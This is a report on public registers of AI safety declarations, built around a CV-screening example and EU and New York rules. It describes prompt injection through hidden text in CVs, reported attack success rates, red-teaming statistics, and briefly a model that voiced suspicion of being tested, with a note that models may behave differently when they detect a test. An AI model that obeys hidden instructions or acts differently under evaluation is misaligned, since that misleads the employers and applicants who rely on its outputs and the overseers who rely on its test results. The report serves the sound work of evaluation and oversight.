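# Public registers of AI safety declarations and how far users can rely on them

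## What registering a safety property means and who relies on it

A public register of AI safety declarations is an official list in which the makers of AI systems enter statements about how safe their systems are, so that other people can look up a statement before they act on it. The idea comes from older registers, such as those for companies and land, which people consult before they sign a contract or buy a house. Most organisations that use AI buy it from someone else, often through more than one firm, and rely on the makers' statements about much of what they buy. A register could make those statements easier to find and harder to retract. Whether it would also make them safer to rely on depends on the accompanying rules about testing, updating and compensation.

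Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A vendor uses the model to build a product that reads and ranks job applicants' CVs. An employer licenses the product for its own hiring and rejects an applicant whose CV the product ranked low. Two declarations are relevant to that rejection. The developer has declared that its model resists instructions hidden in documents, and the vendor has declared that its product selects men and women at similar rates.

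Companies do make statements like the vendor's. Workday, a human-resources software company, stated that it tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups" (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). Rejected applicants are suing Workday in a federal court in California. The judge dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern a practice that harms one group more than others, whatever its designer intended. In November, Workday asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they cannot show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). If Workday is right, a single figure for a product's selection rates may not describe every employer's installation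 of it.

The developer's declaration also addresses a real problem. An applicant can hide text from human readers by making it white on a white page or setting it in one-point type, while the software still extracts every word. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports it in about 1% of 196,682 CVs from the hiring platform hireEZ. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of such CVs rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Some of that growth reflects an increase in CVs overall, since the share with hidden text fell slightly in the latest year. The Star (2025) gives a much higher figure from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, which finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI. The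 difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude text that had become invisible by accident.

For ethical reasons, the hireEZ study did not test how often the hidden-text trick works. It found that over 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only extra material such as a list of skills. The developer's declaration could therefore be true without covering the most common form of the trick, because a model that ignores every hidden instruction may well give credit for a hidden qualification.

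### Why the employer cannot check either claim alone

The employer uses the product over the internet and sees its output. It does not have the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and it has not seen the training data. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that only people inside the companies developing large models had full information about the models' scale, training and capabilities. EU law has now narrowed this gap a little. Since August 2025, according to The National Law Review, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to firms that build on their models and publish a summary of the training content. In the example, the technical information goes to the vendor, and the employer gets whatever the vendor passes on.

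The employer receives test results in condensed form. In its system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a trial with 1,130 hidden attacks across 28 scenarios. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. This declaration is unusually specific, but the scenarios involved coding, using tools and operating a computer, and the attacks tried to make the model leak data or move money. The trial did not cover ranking a CV too high, so the employer would need its own test for that.

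Testing a declared success rate takes more work than it seems to. Suppose the developer declares that a hidden instruction in a CV succeeds 0.2% of the time, and the employer submits 100 doctored CVs to check. If the true rate were 1%, the employer would still have about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of seeing no successes. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, the employer would need around 1,500 doctored CVs without a single success, since $0.998^{1500}$ is about 5%. This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. Success rates can also vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that an attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a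 single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The vendor's claim about men and women looks easier to check because the employer can count whom the product selects, but the count may be inconclusive. Suppose the product passes 20% of 400 male applicants and 15% of 400 female applicants. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the product treated both groups alike. The employer would also have to use the product for hiring before it could check, so it would find any problem only after applicants had been rejected.

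The vendor may also change the model. On the same set of hidden attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, but a vendor that switches models to save money could see the rate rise. In Anthropic's web-browsing tests with safeguards off, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, a model of the same generation. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either. An employer would therefore have to know which model the vendor uses and which safeguards it has switched on.

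The model a customer chooses by name is not always the one that answers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a risky cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model instead, though a CV screener would seldom trigger those filters. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The company says this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the developer shares the employer's difficulty.

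### Who declares and who relies

A *declaration* is a statement by a developer or provider that its AI system has a particular property. This report covers declarations about *safety properties*, which are features of a system, or of its developer's or provider's practices, that relate to harm. Examples include a failure rate of 0.2% and a commitment to test every new version before release. A *register* is an official list, at least partly public, in which developers and providers enter declarations or systems under legal rules. The *registrar* runs the register and decides what to accept, correct or remove.

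*Downstream users* build on or use a system that someone else made. The vendor and the employer are both downstream users, and the vendor depends on the developer's declaration while also making its own. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on a declaration, whether or not they have a contract with its maker. The employer is a relying party, with a contract with the vendor but usually none with the developer. An insurer that set the employer's premium after reading both declarations would be one too. The applicant has probably never seen either declaration, but an applicant who read the vendor's and applied because of it would also be a relying party.

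EU law has its own terms for some of these roles. A *provider* places an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the screening product, and the employer is a deployer. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur also lists the term "downstream provider" for a provider whose system integrates an AI model. This term covers the vendor but not the employer, so it is narrower than "downstream user". An employer that sells or offers the product under its own brand, or substantially modifies it, can become a provider and take on a provider's heavier duties.

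### Publishing, registering and checking

A maker that publishes a document decides what goes in and can usually rewrite it later. For example, Anthropic used to report its models' results on a set of prompt-injection tests called Agent Red Teaming. It retired those tests because its models had been scoring at or near the maximum, and it now reports results on a newer set. That is a fair reason, but a vendor that wants to compare Opus 5 with a model Anthropic tested only on the old set no longer has a common test for the two.

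Registering a safety statement adds an outside record of who made it, about which system and when. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, a category that covers recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, a provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. According to the *Article 71* page, the Commission sets up and maintains the database, but the provider, which has a commercial interest in the system, enters the data about it.

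People readily mistake registration for approval. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns that an entry in its registration and listing database does not denote approval, clearance or authorisation of a facility or its products. In 2020, as imports of protective equipment surged and more companies registered, misleading "registration certificates" also spread, although the agency issues none. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company that uses its registration to create an impression of official approval is guilty of misbranding. The CV vendor could create the same impression by printing "Registered in the EU database" on a sales brochure. The statement would be accurate, but it would show the employer only that the vendor had filed a form.

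Checking means that someone other than the maker examines the evidence for a statement. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it. A check can also come after customers have bought the product. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, finalised an order against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, to settle allegations that the company claimed zero gender or racial bias without the evidence to support it. The CV vendor's claim is similar.

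A registrar can record a check that someone else carried out. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes a proposal by Lorenz for a German AI register that would document legal and ethical reviews done by others. An employer reading such an entry would learn that a review had taken place but would still need to find out what the reviewer examined.

According to a University of Adelaide factsheet, a buyer under the Torrens system of land registration needs to examine only the register, and the state guarantees the title recorded there. If the register is wrong and a buyer loses money by relying on it, an assurance fund pays compensation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites company and land registers in proposing a legal registry for AI. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that registers differ in *legal weight*, meaning what an entry does in law. An entry may only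 give notice that someone made a statement. It may create a presumption, so that a court accepts the statement until someone disproves it. Or, as with Torrens land, it may guarantee compensation.

Without a guarantee, the employer also has to worry about *undeclared binding facts*, which are absent from the register but still create a duty, a claim or a loss for a downstream user. For example, an applicant's right to sue over discrimination exists whether or not anyone has entered it in a register of AI systems.

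### Four legal routes after a false declaration

A warranty is a promise, normally in a contract, that something about the thing sold is true. If the vendor warrants similar selection rates and the rates differ, the employer can claim without proving that the vendor was careless. The applicant generally can't claim under the warranty because they have no contract with the vendor.

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take toward someone to whom they owe a legal duty. The claimant does not need a contract but must prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. Courts tend to be slower to recognise a duty when the only loss is money.

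Product liability makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness. It usually covers injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to claims over a lost job opportunity.

A regulatory penalty is a sanction that a public authority imposes for breaking a rule, and a fine ordinarily goes to the state, not to the person harmed. Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027.

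### What the employer has to find out

Before it acts on the two declarations, the employer needs answers to three questions.

1. Is the declaration true? The developer may have measured badly, or measured something other than what the employer takes the words to mean.
2. Does it describe the system in use? A figure can be right for the model the developer tested and wrong for the version, settings and safeguards inside the vendor's product this month.
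3. Who bears the loss if the answer to either question is no? The employer may have a claim against the vendor, and the vendor one against the developer, while the applicant, who has lost the most, has a contract with neither.

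## What a safety declaration has to say before it can be checked

An employer can check whether a declaration is true only if it knows what would make the declaration false. "Our model resists instructions hidden in documents" doesn't specify this. If the model follows the hidden instructions in one doctored CV out of fifty, the developer can reply that it resisted the other forty-nine. A usable declaration specifies an observation that would refute it, which depends on what the developer or vendor is declaring.

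### Four kinds of declaration

Some declarations describe *measured behaviour*. For example, a vendor might declare that its CV-screening product's pass rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points. To refute this, someone has to repeat the measurement on the same kind of CVs and find a gap too far above two points for chance to explain. One badly treated applicant isn't enough. The choice of groups matters as much as the figure. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) describes Emma DeGraffenreid's failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that a company which hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Similarly, the vendor's declaration could be true even if its product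 rejects most Black women.

Other declarations state that a model lacks a capability, and a single confirmed demonstration of that capability refutes them. In its frontier framework (a developer's published plan for managing the gravest risks of its most capable models), OpenAI sets a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone. A declaration that a model is below the threshold is false if the model can do either, although people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

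Testing provides weak support for a declaration that a model lacks a capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares what testers can learn from a success and from a clean result. If the procedure for confirming a success gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a confirmed success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 20. A clean result barely changes those odds if the capability shows itself only rarely, because a model that has it would usually pass too.

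A declaration that a system cannot do something also has to say why. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates limits that come from the model itself, such as a trained refusal, from limits that the surrounding design imposes. If the CV product cannot send applicants' data elsewhere because the vendor gave it no network access, an engineer can confirm that by inspecting the configuration, but the declaration becomes false as soon as the vendor adds a web-search tool.

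*Commitments about process* describe what the maker does, for example testing every new version before release. One version released without the test refutes the commitment, provided that everyone agrees what counts as the test, and they often don't. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 safety measures from 13 published frameworks and found that "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, covers different actions by different people. A developer that has two engineers spend an afternoon on it could declare that it red-teams every release, and so could one that hires an outside firm for a month. The commitment becomes checkable once it states who does what, before which event, and which record will prove it.

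Lee and colleagues give a sample argument that combines two statements: the system follows the company's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. Test logs could disprove the first statement, but they have no bearing on whether the framework is good enough.

Finally, a provider can make a *statement of legal compliance*, such as the EU's declaration of conformity, in which it signs that a system meets EU requirements. The statement is false if the system breaks any requirement it covers, so it has to name the law, the version of the law and any technical standard the provider applied. The evidence behind such statements varies. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) reports that manufacturers in the United States can often declare a consumer product compliant based on their own tests, but an accepted laboratory has to test children's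 products. If a law sets no maximum failure rate, the employer cannot learn from a truthful statement of compliance how often a hidden instruction works.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 doctored CVs through its model and no hidden instruction succeeds. The true failure rate may still be above zero, as with the employer's check on 100 doctored CVs. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 tests and a true failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%.

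The 95% upper bound is the rate $U$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. People who monitor drug safety call it the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to calculate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, including within age and gender groups. The same calculation works for subgroups of CVs. If only 100 of the 1,000 test CVs were in Polish, the bound for Polish CVs is about 3%, ten times the overall figure.

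| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would mean in 50,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6,955 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 287 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 150 |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 50 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 5 |

The 150 failures in the third row are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this kind of result well. Its evaluation method accepted none of 20 cases that it should have rejected, and the paper states the 13.9% limit and notes that it does not apply to kinds of case outside the sample. The 520 in the second row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

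Kaur argues that results like these are useful when failures are fairly common. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a tester needs only 299 prompts to have a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and seven of the eight public test sets Kaur examined are larger than that. If the model fails on one prompt in 100,000, the tester needs almost 300,000 prompts for the same chance.

Testing many properties also lowers the overall confidence in an entry. If an entry lists ten properties, each with its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be well over 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a standard remedy, dividing the 5% among the properties. With ten properties, each bound then needs 99.5% confidence, and each property needs about 1,770 clean tests to reach the 0.3% bound that 1,000 clean tests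 give at 95% confidence. Repeating a test until it comes out clean also makes the result less reliable. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 64% chance of at least one clean result in 20 runs of 1,000 tests. Kaur wants developers to register their sampling plan and decision rule before they test, which would make such repetition harder to hide.

The formula assumes independent tests, but real test sets tend to reuse a few ideas. The developer's 1,500 doctored CVs might contain only 60 different hidden instructions, with 25 CVs for each. If results for the same instruction have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of tests by $1 + (25-1) \times 0.1 = 3.4$, which leaves the equivalent of about 440 independent tests. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and prefers a model in which the failure rate varies from one instruction to the next. That model gives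 an upper bound of about 0.4%, twice what the developer would get by treating all 1,500 CVs as independent.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test result can depend on how many times each prompt is run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found this even in simple refusal tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the verdict from a single run disagreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts.

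### Attackers and unfamiliar inputs

The bound applies to inputs drawn at random from the same pool as the test inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose one hidden instruction in 10,000 fools the model. A random sample of 1,500 will miss it 86% of the time, and the developer will correctly report a bound of 0.2%. Then an applicant finds the working instruction and posts it on a forum. Every CV that contains it gets through, so the employer's failure rate depends on how many applicants use it. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption that links the test inputs to the real ones.

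Attackers can also try again, and their success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one. In the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would already be 98% after 20, so some attacks evidently keep failing where others succeed at once. Safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. An applicant may have only one submission per vacancy, but anyone who can buy access to the same model can practise on it first, so a single-attempt rate may make the CV product look safer than it is.

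Kaur counts a skilled attacker's whole campaign as a single test, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the team usually beats weak models and seldom beats acceptable ones. If a team breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is weak by nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if a weak model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on half as many. If a team breaks 90% of both, a failed campaign is no evidence either way. A high attack success rate, which developers often cite to show how skilled their testers are, therefore doesn't establish much by itself.

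Real inputs can differ from test inputs even when no one is attacking the system. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real questions. Those were ordinary questions, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. There is some evidence that prompt injection tests lag behind real attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion tricks people use on each other. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 covers what the company calls known attacks.

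How text reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attacker types into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrives through tools or outside content. A CV is outside content, so the chat figure is the wrong one for an employer to rely on. Even the figure for outside content would not cover the hidden lists of skills that make up most of the hidden text in hireEZ's CVs.

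### From "robust to prompt injection" to a register entry

A developer who keeps these problems in mind can rewrite the vague claim as an entry that someone else could test. The model and results here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Model M, release of 3 November 2026, reasoning mode on, document filter on |
| Property | An instruction hidden in a CV does not raise the CV's score |
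| Test population | 1,500 English CVs in PDF, each with a different hidden instruction, drawn at random from 20,000 that an outside firm wrote |
| Metric | Share of CVs that score at least 5 points out of 100 higher than the same CV without the instruction, in any of three runs |
| Threshold | No more than 0.2% |
| Confidence | 0 failures in 1,500 CVs; 95% upper bound 0.2% |
| Conditions of use | Scoring English CVs against a job description; one submission per applicant; no web access or other tools |
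| Date | Tests ran from 10 to 14 November 2026 |
| Who tested | The developer's staff, on CVs that the outside firm chose |

The developer now declares that, under these settings, a hidden instruction noticeably raises the score of at most 0.2% of English CVs from this pool. The employer, or a laboratory it pays, could test another 1,500 CVs from the pool. If the declaration is true, the test should produce three failures or fewer on average. At a true rate of 0.2%, seven or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time, so that result would be good reason to challenge the entry.

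The version field needs to give the model's settings as well as its name. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems, found that readers often cannot identify which model was tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, only 21.2% disclosed anywhere whether the mode was on. If the developer tested with the mode on and the vendor turns it off to save money, the register entry describes a different product from the one people use.

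The maker should disclose how it chose the test inputs. For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI started with a set of harmful requests and removed those that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. That makes sense for comparing its own models, since the removed requests no longer distinguished them. But the failure rate will be higher on the remaining requests than on the full set, so a vendor that compares it with a competitor's result on the full set will be misled.

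The threshold is what the developer promises, and the confidence field holds the evidence for that promise. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the result has promised very little. Without a stated threshold, the employer cannot tell whether a later rate of 0.4% breaks the promise or is only disappointing.

Conditions of use limit what the developer is promising. Lee and colleagues call a declaration with such conditions a constrained claim, and their example is a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. The CV entry covers only English, so an employer in Berlin cannot rely on it for German CVs. Narrow conditions make an entry easier to check but less useful, and a developer could make them so narrow that hardly any customer meets them.

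This entry doesn't contain enough information to check a comparison with an older model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The statement names the older model, but to check it, a reader would also need both models' failure rates on the same test and enough prompts to tell the rates apart. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires roughly 3,700 prompts per model, far more than the 520 in AdvBench.

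### From model cards to safety cases

Several of these fields go back to *FactSheets*, a 2018 paper by Arnold and colleagues, then all at IBM Research. It proposed that makers of AI services publish, voluntarily at first, something like a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier gives written assurance that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. The paper warned that a supplier free to choose its metrics and test conditions may pick flattering ones. It also argued that precise common definitions could make outside testing unnecessary, because customers could repeat the tests themselves. It focused on the finished service because safe components can form an unsafe system, and vice versa. By that reasoning, the CV vendor needs its own entry even if the developer's is perfect.

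Later the same year, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a record of one or two pages with nine sections. These cover, among other things, the model's version, intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, decision thresholds, test data and results for different groups of people. The card includes a prompt for who developed the model but none for who tested it.

Developers' current system cards are far longer, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages. VentureBeat reports that it breaks down attack success rates by how the model is used, the number of attempts and the safeguard setting, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt-injection scores without the breakdown by use. But Kaur examined nine such documents from leading developers and found that only one result was reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents had the information about related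 prompts that readers need to correct for clustering.

A safety declaration can give exact numbers and still omit the one users need. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Because users receive individual responses, they need the rate per response, which the card leaves out.

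*Evaluation Cards* (2026) aims to standardise how AI tests are reported. It draws on 52 papers on the subject to build a five-part framework that follows the stages of an evaluation. The framework can improve the evidence behind a register entry, but someone still has to argue that a well-reported test supports the declaration.

A *safety case* contains that argument. It sets out a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In the example, the claim would be that the CV product is safe for ranking English applications, and the developer's 1,500 tests would be one piece of evidence. The vendor would still have to argue that its own applicants resemble the test population.

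Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools for building, validating and storing safety cases. Developers use a Builder to assemble a safety case and update it as test results arrive. Government bodies or accredited outside firms use a Validator to check whether the case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. A Registry then stores only verified cases, so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes. This is stricter than the EU database, where providers enter their own data. However, the Registry is intended mainly for regulators and auditors, so an employer would need separate permission to see the cases, or a public summary.

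The material that would go into such a registry still varies in quality. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases often include the claim that a system is no worse than some baseline but don't establish how safe the baseline is. Many also leave out whether the evidence is recent, independent or reproducible. At most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after release.

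A clean result is informative only if the test would have caught a bad model, and the CV entry above gives no evidence that its test would have. Kaur therefore asks developers to run the same test on a *positive control*, a model they know has the weakness. The developer of Model M could take a version that obeys hidden instructions and run the 1,500 CVs through it. If the test flagged that version only occasionally, the zero for Model M would mean little, and even less if Model M behaves differently when it detects a test. Developers routinely build such control models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests catch them.

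## Public registers of AI systems that already exist

The sample entry for Model M had fields for the test population, the threshold and the confidence bound. Today's government registers collect much less information, and most of them list only the algorithms that public bodies use themselves. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites a count of 69 active registers worldwide by 2024, four years after Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers. The EU, New York and China also require companies to file.

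### The EU database of high-risk systems

The CV product is recruitment software, so its vendor has to file an entry in the EU database. The model's developer doesn't, because the duty covers high-risk systems and a general-purpose model isn't one in itself. The employer has to file only if it is a public authority or acts for one. Most entries are public, but only the Commission and certain national authorities can read those about law enforcement, migration and border control. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register at national level rather than in the EU database.

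Section A of the Act's Annex VIII lists 13 items the vendor must submit, as reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for the CV product.

| Items in Annex VIII, Section A | What the vendor might enter |
|---|---|
| 1–3. Provider, person who files, EU representative | Names, addresses and contact details |
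| 4. Trade name and a reference that identifies the system | CV Ranker, version 4 |
| 5. Intended purpose, and the components and functions the system supports | Ranks CVs against a job description, for recruiters to review |
| 6. Basic, concise description of the data used and the operating logic | Text of the CV and the job description; a language model scores the match |
| 7. Status | On the market |
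| 8–9. Details and scanned copy of a notified body's certificate | Blank |
| 10. Member States where the system is available | Germany, Ireland, Poland |
| 11. EU declaration of conformity | Signed copy |
| 12. Instructions for use | Electronic copy |
| 13. Web address for more information (optional) | The vendor's product page |

Items 8 and 9 stay blank because the Act lets the vendor assess a recruitment system without a notified body (a private organisation authorised to assess products against EU rules). The vendor doesn't have to name the language model it uses or give the model's version or settings.

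The declaration of conformity in item 11 is a short document that the vendor signs and dates. In it, the vendor identifies itself and the system, accepts sole responsibility for the declaration, and states that the system complies with the Act and, if it processes personal data, with data protection law. The vendor also lists any technical standards it relied on. The employer can use the declaration to see who is responsible for these statements and which standards to look up.

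None of the 13 items is a test result. The Act requires the vendor to keep technical documentation with dated and signed test reports, including the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but it isn't part of the database entry. If the vendor tests the system on real applicants before launch, it must register the trial with a summary of its plan. Only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products on sale) can see that registration unless the vendor agrees to publish it.

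If a performance figure reaches the database, it will probably be in item 12, the instructions for use. The Act requires these to give the level of accuracy users can expect and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people. A conscientious vendor could include its pass rates for men and women and the test conditions, but another could decide that a breakdown wasn't appropriate and give only an overall accuracy figure. For an employer with time to open only one document, the instructions are the best choice.

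Public employers have to disclose a little more. Under Section C of Annex VIII, a city council would have to enter its own contact details, those of the person filing, and a link to the vendor's entry. It would also have to summarise the findings of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where the law requires one, its data protection impact assessment. These summaries are the only assessment findings that have their own field in the annex. The council would write them about its own use of the product, probably without having seen the vendor's test reports.

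Nobody has to check what a vendor enters in the database before it appears there. The European Commission provides technical support and is the "controller", the party legally responsible for the database's personal data. A market surveillance authority can investigate the vendor later.

The Act has no fine specifically for a false entry. Its lower fine, for incorrect or misleading information, applies to answers to requests from an authority or notified body, and a database entry isn't such an answer. A false or outdated entry would more plausibly breach the vendor's duty to register and keep its entry up to date, which falls under the higher ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The larger of these figures applies to large companies and the smaller to small and medium-sized ones, so a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000.

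The developer's model may appear on a separate list of models with "systemic risk", which the Act requires the Commission to publish. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Being listed suggests that the model is powerful, but it is no evidence either way about how the model handles hidden instructions in CVs.

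### How the 2026 amendments changed registration

The EU rewrote parts of the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The main duties for uses such as recruitment therefore start only in December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

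The legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. They did not postpone the registration article, which is in Section 5, so on its face the duty to register has applied since 2 August 2026. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, noted the mismatch a few days before that date. A vendor could argue that it has no high-risk system to register until December 2027, because the rules that make a recruitment system high-risk are in Section 1 and don't apply until then.

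For now the dispute has little practical effect, because the database isn't running. The German study found no working public version in February 2026, and Henning reports that the European Commission expects to open it only in the second half of 2027. The Commission has a prototype page, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, marked "POC" (proof of concept). On it, the Commission calls the site the "official database" and promises a comprehensive view of the AI systems in use across the EU. Even a finished database couldn't give that view, because private deployers don't register their use.

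Older products may never appear in the register. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV product on sale since 2025 could therefore stay exempt from the Act, including registration, as long as the vendor does not significantly change its design. Products intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Lagodinsky warned that this rewards companies for launching early, above all with the riskiest systems, which carry the most obligations. Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying, expects some companies to take advantage of the exemption.

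The amendments nearly removed another group of systems from the database. A vendor whose product is used in an area on the Act's list can still decide that it isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into a standard layout. The Act requires the vendor to register that decision, and the Commission proposed dropping this requirement. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators criticised it as a possible loophole. The final deal kept the requirement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

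Section B of Annex VIII governs these entries. In the 2024 Act, it listed nine items, including the product's intended purpose, the exemption the provider relies on and a short summary of the provider's reasons, but not a declaration of conformity or instructions for use. *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the information requirements under the deal as reduced, so these entries will contain little detail. They are still useful because a rejected applicant's lawyer can read the vendor's reasoning in them. A vendor whose product ranks people would struggle to write a convincing summary, since the Act denies the exemption to systems that profile individuals.

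### New York's disclosure statement

New York's register starts on 1 January 2027. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires filings from "large frontier developers", broadly the biggest companies that build the most capable models, but not from the vendor or the employer. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a state office, and they must pay a share of the office's costs.

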